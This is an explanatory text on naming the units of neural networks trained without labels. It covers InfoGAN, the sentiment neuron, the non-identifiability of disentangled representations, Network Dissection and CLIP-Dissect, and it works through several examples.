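Matching values to digits takes few labels. Suppose 95% of the images assigned to each value show the same digit. If a person labels one image per value, the chance that all ten names are right is about 60%. With three images per value (30 labels) and a majority vote, the chance rises to 93%, and with five per value (50 labels) it is about 99%. Measuring the error rate takes more labels. Even with 100, a true error rate of 5% could easily be measured as anything from 1% to 9%.

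Chen and colleagues describe the method as needing "no supervision of any kind". It used no labels, but they chose ten equally probable values because they knew that MNIST has ten digits, which are about equally common. The objective alone doesn't explain why the code captured digits. If the generator had made upright digits for one value and increasingly slanted ones for the other nine, the image would have revealed the code just as well, and the mutual information would also have been 2.30. Digit shape was presumably the easiest difference for the generator to use, given the data and the design of the networks.

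### The sentiment unit

Networks trained on text can also develop units that correspond to named classes. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly the next character in English) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels for whether a review was positive or negative.

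They then trained simple classifiers on labelled text, with the 4,096 activations as input. A penalty on the size of the classifiers' weights pushed most weights to zero, so the remaining ones showed which units were useful. One unit stood out, and its activations for IMDB film reviews formed two clearly separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. This one unit therefore held nearly all the information about sentiment that a simple classifier could extract. It is a much cleaner case than the face unit, which Le and colleagues chose and scored on the same images.

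Labels were used to identify the unit among 4,096 candidates and to set its threshold. IMDB supplies 25,000 labelled reviews for training, but far fewer can be enough for a useful classifier. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a classifier using all the units matched some baselines with about a dozen labelled examples and beat every earlier result with a few hundred. On Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples.

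A rough calculation suggests why so few labelled reviews could be enough. Suppose the sign of one unit always agrees with the sentiment, and the signs of the other 4,095 are like coin tosses. Each labelled review eliminates about half of the remaining wrong units. After 12 reviews, about one wrong unit is left, and after 20 the chance that any remains is about 0.4%. The real unit's sign is sometimes wrong and the other units aren't random, so the number of reviews needed must be higher, but not necessarily in the thousands.

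Radford and colleagues also tested the unit's effect on the network's output. When they held it at 1, the network generated positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, it generated negative ones, though some of these still contained positive sentences. This supports the name by showing that the unit influences what the network writes, which classification scores can't show. It doesn't show that every text model will develop such a unit. They had chosen to train on product reviews because these were similar to the text in their sentiment tasks, and the network had no noticeable advantage over other unlabelled methods at telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

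### Mixtures that fit the data equally well

A network trained without labels may have no single unit that matches a given class. Researchers often assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's size, position and brightness, determine each image, and they call a code disentangled if each factor has its own unit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee such a code.

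Their theorem concerns any set of two or more independent factors z₁, z₂, … that vary continuously. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In words, a change in any one factor changes every component of f(z). The mixed version is just as good an account of the data as the original.

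Two factors are enough to see how this works. Let z₁ be an object's brightness and z₂ its size, and let both be independent standard Gaussians (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) is proportional to e^{−(z₁² + z₂²)/2}, so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change this distance, so u² + v² = z₁² + z₂². The pair (u, v) therefore has the same density as (z₁, z₂), which makes u and v independent standard Gaussians too.

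Suppose a decoder turns brightness and size into images. A second decoder could take u and v, rotate them back to brightness and size, and then apply the first decoder. Both would produce the same images with the same frequencies. In the second model, one code unit is high for large, bright objects and the other for large, dim ones. People would prefer the description in terms of brightness and size, but no number of unlabelled images could show that it was the right one. Almost any other angle of rotation would also give units that mix the two properties, so there are infinitely many such models.

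Rotation alone doesn't preserve every distribution. If two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The proof therefore converts each factor to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the pair, and converts back. For example, factors of 0.9 and 0.5 become Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and −0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.18. Both numbers have changed, but across all the data the new pairs still fill the square evenly.

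A mixture is a bigger obstacle to naming than a change in the order of the units. When the order changes, the brightness unit still exists somewhere, and labelled examples can locate it. In the rotated code there is no such unit, although a classifier could still recover brightness by combining two units. (Rotating the units of an already trained network is also a way to test whether its single units are special.)

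The theorem covers all possible ways of generating data, so it doesn't predict that a particular network will learn a mixture. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable network can exploit. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to an individual digit class, which doesn't vary continuously.

### Twelve thousand models

To find out what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They tested six methods designed to produce disentangled codes without labels, each with six settings and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets. Most of the images were simple computer graphics whose true factors are known. One dataset placed small shapes on patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*.

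All six methods are variants of the variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives each code unit a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single number, and training penalises codes that differ from independent standard Gaussians. The simplest variant, the β-VAE, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the decoder can reconstruct the image x from its code z. In the second, D measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from the Gaussians p(z), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

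The six measures of disentanglement used to score each model all require knowing the true factors. One of them, the mutual information gap, is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative units carry about a factor. If those units carry 60% and 55% of the information about brightness, the gap is only 5 percentage points, so neither is clearly the brightness unit.

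The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. A good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a poor run with a good setting. Finding a clean unit for some factor in a single network trained without labels is therefore weak evidence that the next run will have one.

Locatello and colleagues then looked for a way to pick out the good models without labels. Quantities such as the reconstruction error, which can be computed without labels, showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. The team also tried using the best setting from one dataset on another. This did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time on the same measure and 54.9% of the time on a different measure, compared with about 50% for choosing at random. Even with a good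 setting, some random seeds give worse models than others, and those models still have to be identified.

These results come from one family of models on fairly artificial images, and the researchers fixed the range of settings in advance, so better settings may exist. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that the measures don't always agree on which codes are disentangled. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) mentions a newer approach that selects models by their stability and may reduce the need for labels, but still calls selection without labels an open problem.

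### Assumptions that rule out the mixtures

The theorem leaves room for assumptions about the data or the model, and several groups have looked for ones strong enough to identify the factors. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that each factor changes the image in its own direction. If f is the function that turns factors into an image, then

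$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Each derivative lists how fast every pixel changes as one factor increases, and the condition requires any two of these lists to be at right angles. The proof also needs a technical condition on how the factors interact, and it assumes that every combination of factor values can occur. Temperature and altitude satisfy this last assumption, for example, because a room on a mountain can be heated. Under these assumptions, the data provably determine the factors, even if the factors are correlated. A separate result for independent factors allows at most one of them to be Gaussian, which excludes the brightness and size example.

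They tested this on artificial data with three, six and nine factors, in 720 training runs. Without the right-angle condition, the networks fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Adding the condition made recovery much better, and often close to perfect.

Simon and colleagues also think the condition explains why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed. The encoder adds noise to each code unit separately, which earlier work had shown to push the network towards right angles. A rotation leaves the overall distribution of codes unchanged but generally mixes the noise between units, so rotation does affect training. When they replaced the encoder's noise with a more flexible kind, the mutual information gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on one set of simple shapes and from 0.228 to 0.062 on another. This supports their explanation, though the scores varied a lot between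 seeds and even the higher ones are low.

They present their result as a challenge to the view that unlabelled disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with the theorem, which shows only that some assumption is necessary. It seems doubtful that photographs generally satisfy their assumption. For example, making a lamp brighter and moving it closer to an object change many of the same pixels in the same direction, although people easily treat them as different changes.

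*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) assumes that the probability density of the factors has sudden jumps of a certain kind. It doesn't require a right-angle condition or independent factors, but its result is coarser, identifying only the interval that a factor's value falls in.

Another solution is to observe something besides the images. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that a model can't be identified if its code has one fixed distribution for all the data. They let the distribution depend on an extra variable, such as the time at which an image was recorded or a class label. Suppose brightness has variance 4 and size has variance 1 in one group of images, and the variances are swapped in a second group. In the first group, the rotated quantities u and v then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are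 no longer independent, and the mixture can be ruled out. One group wouldn't be enough, because rescaling the two factors would make its distribution round again, but no single rescaling does this for both groups.

At best, these theorems identify the factors but not their order. Simon and colleagues explicitly allow an arbitrary permutation of the factors, and so does *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), where the extra variable can be a time segment, class label or experimental condition. Even when the assumptions hold perfectly and each unit matches one factor, the units still have to be named.

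### Choosing a model with a hundred labels

A more practical reply is to use a few labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019), some of the researchers behind the theorem trained more than 52,000 further models on four datasets. In one part of the study, they trained models without labels in groups of 36, using six settings with six seeds each. They scored every model on a small labelled set, kept the best, and checked the scores against 10,000 other samples.

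One hundred labelled examples were enough to pick out good models, at least with the mutual information gap and one other measure. That is between 0.01% and 0.5% of the images, depending on the dataset. A third measure worked less well with so few labels, because it requires training a classifier for each factor, and in one dataset the factor for the type of car has 183 possible values.

Model selection still worked when the researchers reduced each factor to at most five coarse values, and it worsened only slightly when 10% of the labels were random. Labelling just two of the factors hurt more, though the scores remained useful. They advise labelling more factors coarsely instead of fewer factors precisely. When they also used the labels during training, with as few as 100 examples, the models did better than those trained without labels and selected afterwards.

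"One hundred labels" slightly understates the labelling, since each example normally came with the value of every factor. The datasets also have a known and complete list of factors, which nobody has for ordinary photographs. The result is still encouraging for naming, because if 100 examples are enough to pick a good model out of 36, checking a proposed name doesn't have to be a large project.

Researchers sometimes train many models and keep the one whose pictures look most sensible. Locatello and colleagues argue that this is also a form of supervision and should be made explicit. The same applies to activation maximisation. If someone trains ten networks and publishes the one with the clearest synthetic face, a person's idea of a face has helped to choose the network.

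### Human choices in unlabelled images

Lao extends this argument to the training images, which already reflect the choices of photographers and dataset compilers. An image search for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right, and a search for "tiger" returns mostly tigers in standard poses near the middle of the picture. People have therefore done much of the work of separating objects from their surroundings before a network is trained on such images.

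The units a network forms also depend on how people choose to train it. Some networks, such as DINOv3, learn to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, and people choose which alterations to use. Flipping a photograph left to right is harmless if it shows a dog, but it can reverse the meaning of a road sign. A network trained to ignore such flips is unlikely to form separate units for "turn left" and "turn right".

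Lao cites the DINO family of networks as evidence. These networks got better at classifying ImageNet photographs as their training sets of object-centred images grew, but worse when the added images were more generic. This fits the argument, but ImageNet photographs are also mostly centred on one object, so training on similar pictures should help even if the argument is wrong.

One objection is that every kind of learning involves human choices, which would make the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning mostly a matter of terminology. Lao agrees that the choices are unavoidable, and even useful, but thinks researchers should state them. Lao proposes a checklist covering the source of the data, any filtering and the alterations used in training. Lao also accepts that some helpful structure comes from the world and not from people, such as the independent movement of separate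 objects in a video.

Choices such as using ten code values in InfoGAN, or training the network with the sentiment unit on product reviews, help explain why units or codes end up close to human classes. They don't determine which unit or code corresponds to which class, so naming still needs labels, but fewer of them.

### When the labels don't settle the name

Majority assignment names a unit even when the unit matches no class. A unit whose 100 images are 34 threes, 33 fives and 33 eights becomes a "3" unit because of one image. The remedy is to leave a unit unnamed unless it matches a class clearly better than it would if the labels were shuffled at random.

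A unit that matches several classes is harder to deal with, because its score for each of them can look good. Diehl and Cook's largest network misclassified 7s as 9s about 40 times in 10,000 test digits. Many of these 7s had a stroke through the middle that made them look like a 9 with a gap, so neurons named "9" were likely to fire for them. More labels would show how often such a neuron responds to other digits, but wouldn't make it respond only to 9s. The same problem arises when a unit responds to a mix of factors. In the brightness and size example, u has a correlation of 0.71 with brightness and v has one of −0.71. Someone who had labels only for brightness might call them the "bright" unit and the "dim" unit, and never notice that both depend just as much on size.

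A unit may also match a class that nobody has labelled. With 6,400 neurons and ten digits, Diehl and Cook's network had an average of 640 neurons per digit, and these presumably differed in the style of digit they responded to most strongly. One might respond only to 7s with a bar through them. MNIST has a label for 7 but none for the bar, so the neuron gets a name that is correct but too broad. The sentiment unit is similarly ambiguous, since the label "positive" fits both a pleasant tone and a recommendation to see the film. Its activation follows the local sentiment as the text goes on, which suggests tone more than a final verdict.

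New labels can solve this last problem if someone thinks of the right class. That is fairly easy with pictures of digits, but Locatello and colleagues warn that it may be much harder for data that people can't interpret as readily as images. A unit that scores poorly on every available class may match nothing people have a word for, or the right class may not have been labelled yet. To find out, someone has to guess what the class might be and collect examples of it.

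## Scoring units against a dictionary of labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) starts from 1,197 concepts that a unit might detect, with labelled examples of each. The method compares every unit in a network with every concept and names the unit after the concept that fits best. It avoids synthetic images because a person has to interpret each one, which takes too long for a large network. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the experiments.

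### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues call their list Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. They made it by merging five existing collections of labelled images.

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average examples per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

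(The rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind.)

Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. One pixel can have several labels; a pixel on a black cat's front leg, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". A program assigned the colour labels. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and dropped every concept with fewer than ten examples.

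### From activations to a name

For each image, a convolutional unit produces a grid with one activation per position. The method uses these grids to name the unit as follows.

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
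4. Measure how well the mask overlaps the pixels labelled with each concept.
5. Take the concept with the highest score, and name the unit after it if the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. If M is the unit's mask and L the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same kind as the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives an equivalent definition: the probability that the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the probability that at least one of the two holds.

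If the images contain a million pixels in total, the mask of a unit covers 5,000 of them. Suppose 20,000 pixels show dogs and 2,500 of these are in the mask. The union is then 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,500 = 22,500 pixels, and the IoU is 2,500/22,500, or about 0.11. The unit is labelled "dog" unless another concept scores higher.

### What a score of 0.04 allows

In this example, the unit would still pass if only 962 pixels of its mask, or 19%, showed dogs. Four fifths of its strongest responses could then fall on other things, and it would miss 95% of the dog pixels.

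A score of 0.04, the threshold, is good evidence that the unit's strongest responses are associated with dogs. A mask placed at random would cover about 100 dog pixels and score 0.004, a tenth of the threshold. The highest possible score is only 0.25, because the mask has 5,000 pixels and the concept covers 20,000. The enlarged grid is also coarse, so some of the misses may lie just beside a dog. Even so, a score of 0.04 doesn't justify calling the unit a dog detector in the ordinary sense.

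Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold alters how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular unit's name is justified.

The other threshold, the 0.5% of activations that form the mask, can change a unit's name. Zhou and colleagues show one unit that matches paintings and another that matches horses at 0.5%. When they included weaker activations, both matched the colour brown best. This is partly because, with a 0.5% mask, a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can't reach 0.04 even if the whole mask lies inside it, so the method favours narrower concepts. But both names also fit the unit's behaviour, since "horse" describes its strongest responses and "brown" describes a wider range of them. A synthetic image shows only the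 maximum, so it would be more likely to suggest "horse".

A unit with a low IoU can also be a fairly good detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a network trained to name scenes, whose labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". One unit still matched airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. This version of the method uses the top 1% of activations, and a segmentation program marks 1,825 concepts in place of hand-made labels. On ImageNet, whose classes include two kinds of airplane, a single threshold on the unit's activation gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it.

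As with the face unit, most flagged pictures would still not show an airplane, because airplanes are rare. If both shares are 85.6% and 200 of 100,000 photographs show airplanes, about one flagged picture in 85 shows an airplane.

The 2020 study also tested what the units do, which an overlap score doesn't measure. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching them off lowered the network's balanced accuracy for that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell by less than one percentage point. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses these units to recognise ski resorts than any overlap with labelled snow.

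### Do people accept the names?

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic names for units in AlexNet, trained on the Places205 collection of photographs labelled by scene, against descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic names.

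Raters accepted the automatic names much more often for some kinds of concept than for others. In that layer, they accepted 75% of the object names, against 90% of the human descriptions of the same units. For textures, they accepted 39% of the automatic names and 96% of the human descriptions. For scenes, they accepted slightly more of the automatic names (86%) than of the human descriptions (81%). In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of automatic names overall, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden's limited vocabulary for simple colours and textures.

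The percentages cover only 194 of the layer's 256 units, because Bau and colleagues had left out the 62 whose human descriptions raters had rejected. The automatic method therefore produced an acceptable name for about 138 units, or 54% of the layer, plus any it might have named well among the 62. Leaving those units out also favours the human descriptions, since each remaining one had already passed one round of voting. The raters saw only the most active patches, so they couldn't judge whether a name fits the unit's weaker responses.

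Some disagreements are hard to call errors. The program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person said "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where a person said "windows".

### Rotating the units

Naming single units assumes that they are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most activated each and concluded that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. If they were right, a name for unit 7 would be no more informative than a name for an arbitrary mixture of all the units.

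Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing the units deliberately. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation Q, the 256-dimensional version of turning brightness and size by 45 degrees. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with a typical weight of 1/16. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, then

$$g(f(x)) = g\big(Q^{T}\,(Q f(x))\big)$$

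so undoing the rotation recovers exactly the same answers. The rotated layer contains all the information that the original did.

Rotating the units reduced the number of distinct concepts they matched by 80%. The drop was smaller for smaller rotations. If meaningful concepts lay in most directions, the rotated units would have matched about as many concepts as the original units, though different ones.

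Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network could learn from the rotated units. They took a version of AlexNet trained on Places365, a similar collection with 365 kinds of scene, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, even though the rotation had removed most of the nameable units.

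Single units in that network match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do, which supports reading them individually. The comparison also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between the two. For heads, Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture whose top images looked highly consistent, but which overlapped with heads across the whole dataset less than the best single unit did. The top images alone would not have revealed this.

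One likely reason for the difference is that the curve after each weighted sum acts on every unit separately, so the network's design doesn't treat all directions alike. The theorem on mixed factors doesn't rule this out. But Zhou and colleagues rotated only networks trained with labels, so we don't know how well the 80% figure would hold for networks trained without them, such as the 2012 video network or DINOv3.

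The alignment also depends on how a network is trained. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, the network classified scenes slightly better but far fewer of its units matched concepts. They suspect that rescaling lets the units rotate more easily during training.

Beating random directions is also a fairly low standard. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a search for good directions in ResNet18. Of the 512 directions learned, 407 passed the same 0.04 threshold, and together they matched 269 concepts, including 165 scenes and 66 objects. So the rotation experiment doesn't show that single units are the best things to name.

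Polysemantic units limit the result further. In the dog example, suppose the other half of the unit's mask falls on cars, which cover 15,000 pixels. The overlap with cars is then 2,500/17,500, or 0.14, which is higher than the 0.11 for dogs, so the method names the unit "car" even though half of its strongest responses are to dogs. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs. Each such unit adds only one concept to the count, which doesn't show that the unit also responds to another.

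Zhou and colleagues, the separate group that developed EnergyDPS, ran a small automated test and found that pictures of 100 random sparse autoencoder features were substantially more interpretable than pictures of 100 random units. This is compatible with the rotation experiment, because single units can be much more interpretable than random mixtures of units and still less interpretable than carefully chosen mixtures.

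### The early self-supervised networks

Units in any convolutional network can be scored against Broden, so Zhou and colleagues used it to compare training with and without labels. They examined 12 self-supervised networks, all but one based on AlexNet. The networks' training tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from an image, putting video frames in order, predicting the sound that goes with a frame, and adding colour to a grey photograph.

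The network trained on Places365 had detectors for the largest number of distinct concepts. The networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The sound network did have some object and part detectors, perhaps because its task required recognising people and cars, and the puzzle network had units for heads.

The colourising network had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues take this as a hint that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. That explanation fits the puzzle network better than the colourising network, whose whole task was to predict colour. A simpler explanation is that the colourising network's input was grey. Its units could respond to grass, but they could not distinguish a green wall from a red one of the same brightness.

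The comparison also could not separate the effect of the training task from that of the training images, because the networks differed in both. Broden takes its scene labels and many of its object labels from a collection of scenes, which may have favoured the networks trained on Places.

### Later networks trained without labels

*UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) made a better controlled comparison by training the same architecture, ResNet-50, on the same ImageNet photographs with 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the labels. The networks learned by contrast: they were trained to give similar outputs to altered copies of one photograph and different outputs to different photographs. Where labels were available, they were also trained to give similar outputs to photographs of the same class.

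The contrastive network trained without labels had more units above the IoU threshold than an ordinary classifier trained on all the labels. Dai and colleagues raised the number further by adding labels, but changing the training method had a larger effect. The number of *distinct* concepts followed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. Dai and colleagues suggest that this count is unreliable because it includes only the best-matching concept for each unit, even if the unit detects several. The 2017 networks' poor results therefore seem to have come from their training tasks rather than the absence of labels.

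In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also dissected an image generator, a generative adversarial network trained on unlabelled pictures of kitchens. In its fifth layer, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. A generator's units act before the picture exists, so they can help to produce an object but can't detect one. A similar network learned to generate churches from photographs in which nobody had marked the trees. Switching off 20 units that matched trees removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

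For self-supervised transformers, the closest later measurement uses a different score. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, compared DINOv2, trained on images alone, with a transformer of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. Each summarises an image in 768 numbers, which play the role of units here. They labelled 1,000 photographs with 12 broad classes and recorded only whether each unit was positive or negative. A unit's score for a class is

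$$\frac{1 + |p_{\text{class}} - p_{\text{rest}}|}{2}$$

where the two p's are the shares of photographs in and outside the class for which the unit is positive. A unit that is positive for 80% of cats and 30% of everything else scores 0.75, while an uninformative one scores about 0.5.

In DINOv2, at least one unit scored above 0.70 for 9 of the 12 classes, compared with 11 in the network trained with labels. The bigger difference is in how many units did so. For cats there were 26 in DINOv2 and 48 in the other network, and for dogs there were none and 8. The class in the middle of the range had 3 or 4 such units in DINOv2 and about 13 in the other. (The paper gives medians of 5 and 12, which don't quite match its own class counts.)

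A fixed threshold of 0.70 is too easy to reach by chance when a class is small. With only 12 photographs of furniture, about five of the 768 units would reach it if every unit were positive or negative at random, and two of DINOv2's units did. With 118 photographs of dogs, a unit would almost never score above 0.60 by chance, so DINOv2's best dog unit, at 0.67, shows a real but modest signal even though it missed the threshold. Nalagatla and colleagues did compare the scores in the layer below with a random baseline, and all 12 classes scored above it in both networks.

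Much of what DINOv2 represents is also spread over many units. Fifty selected units voting together separated animals from other things with an AUC of 0.831. AUC is the probability that a random animal photograph scores higher than a random photograph of something else. A classifier trained to weight all 768 units reached 0.931. For the network trained with labels, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.977 and 0.978. This agrees with the 2026 human comparison, in which people found DINOv2's features harder to understand than those of a transformer trained with labels. Unlike scores based on Broden's pixel labels, neither result measures where in the image a unit responds.

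### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Bau and colleagues say that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set". A unit that responds to the corner of a room will score badly, because Broden has no label for room corners. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools may also score badly, because those legs make up only a small part of the pixels labelled "chair". In both cases the method reports no detector. Colin and colleagues object that the method equates matching a listed concept with being understandable.

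A dictionary of single words can also miss combinations. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, point out that a network might represent red apples without representing "red" or "apple" separately. They group images that a network represents similarly, instead of examining single units, and test how well a simple model can predict an image's group from all its labels together. If "red" and "apple" jointly predict a group, the group has a meaning that neither word alone would reveal. This measures how far a whole network sorts images in ways people can describe, but it leaves the units unnamed. The method also needs a wide range of labels, and Laina and colleagues get many of them from existing classifiers trained on labelled data.

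Network Dissection can thus name units in a network trained without labels, but it needs a very large number of labels to do so. Choosing among a few dozen models took about a hundred labelled examples, whereas Broden has tens of thousands of images, most of them labelled pixel by pixel. People need to label the images only once, because the same labels can be used for every network. But they have to decide in advance which concepts to label, and to add one they must mark it in many photographs. One way to avoid this is to use images without pixel labels. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) did this with a program based on CLIP, which chose names for the units of DINOv2 and three other transformers from 20,000 common English words.

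## Naming units with models trained on images and text

CLIP can take the place of labelled examples because it measures how well any word fits any picture. Its two networks, one for images and one for text, turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step took a batch of captioned images and moved each image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. After training, CLIP can compare a photograph with the word "heron" even if nobody has labelled that photograph.

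Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used these similarities to name the units of other networks.

### Comparing a unit with a word

1. Collect a set of photographs, which need no labels, and a list of words.
2. Compute CLIP's similarity between every photograph and every word.
3. Run the photographs through the network under study and record the unit's average activation for each one.
4. Name the unit after the word whose similarities best match its activations.

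The photographs are the only link between CLIP and the network under study, so the method also works for a network that learned from images alone. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, without their labels, and the 20,000 most common English words.

For each photograph, the method converts CLIP's similarities between the photograph and the words into probabilities that add up to 1. It also gives more weight to photographs that activate the unit more strongly.

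| Photograph | Unit's activation | Weight | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat in a garden | 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Empty sofa | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If q(x) is the weight of photograph x and p(t|x) the probability of word t for that photograph, the word's score is

$$\sum_x \log\big(1 + q(x)\,[\,p(t \mid x) - 1\,]\big) - \log p(t)$$

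Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so each photograph contributes a factor. The cat on the sofa has a weight of 1 and contributes 0.5 for either word. The cat in the garden contributes 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 1) = 0.91 for "cat" and 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.19 for "sofa". The empty sofa has a weight of 0, so it contributes 1 for both. The products are 0.455 for "cat" and 0.095 for "sofa".

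The last term, p(t), is the average of this product over all the units in the layer. Subtracting its logarithm stops a word that suits almost every unit from being chosen every time. Here "cat" is chosen over "sofa" unless its average is nearly five times as high.

In the real method, the weight falls from 0.998 for the photograph that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the other 49,900, which therefore have no direct effect on the match. Ignoring them makes the naming much more accurate. Oikarinen and Weng found the right name for 95.0% of the output units of a ResNet-50 with the weighted score, but for only 15.9% with a plain cosine similarity, which uses every photograph.

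But this also discards evidence. If the hundred strongest photographs all showed cats on sofas, "cat" and "sofa" could score about the same, even if the unit had not responded to hundreds of photographs of empty sofas.

### How often the word fits

The 95.0% figure comes from a favourable test, in which the word list was ImageNet's 1,000 class names and the units were trained to detect those classes. A more informative comparison used a network trained to name scenes and tested the 267 output units whose classes also appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect, which used Broden's photographs and concept names but none of its labels, named 58% of these units exactly right. Network Dissection, which used the labels, named 44%. CLIP-Dissect named the units of five layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

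Hidden units are harder to name. For 500 randomly chosen hidden units, the description was a good match for 65.5% on average. The method averages each unit's activation over the whole image, which discards information about where in the picture the unit responds. It also sometimes picks a more complex concept than is justified by the photographs.

In one test, Oikarinen and Weng used the photographs of CIFAR-100, which include no birds. The method still correctly named 22 of 59 output units for bird species, including one for the little blue heron, which responded most strongly to photographs of things like dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP evidently rated "little blue heron" as relatively similar to the pictures that slightly activated the unit. This depended on CLIP having learned roughly what a heron looks like from the captioned images it was trained on.

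### Names across the layers of a transformer

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on four vision transformers of the same design. One was trained with labels, one was CLIP's own image network, and two were trained on images alone: DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder, which fills in missing parts of a picture. They named 768 units in each of the 12 layers.

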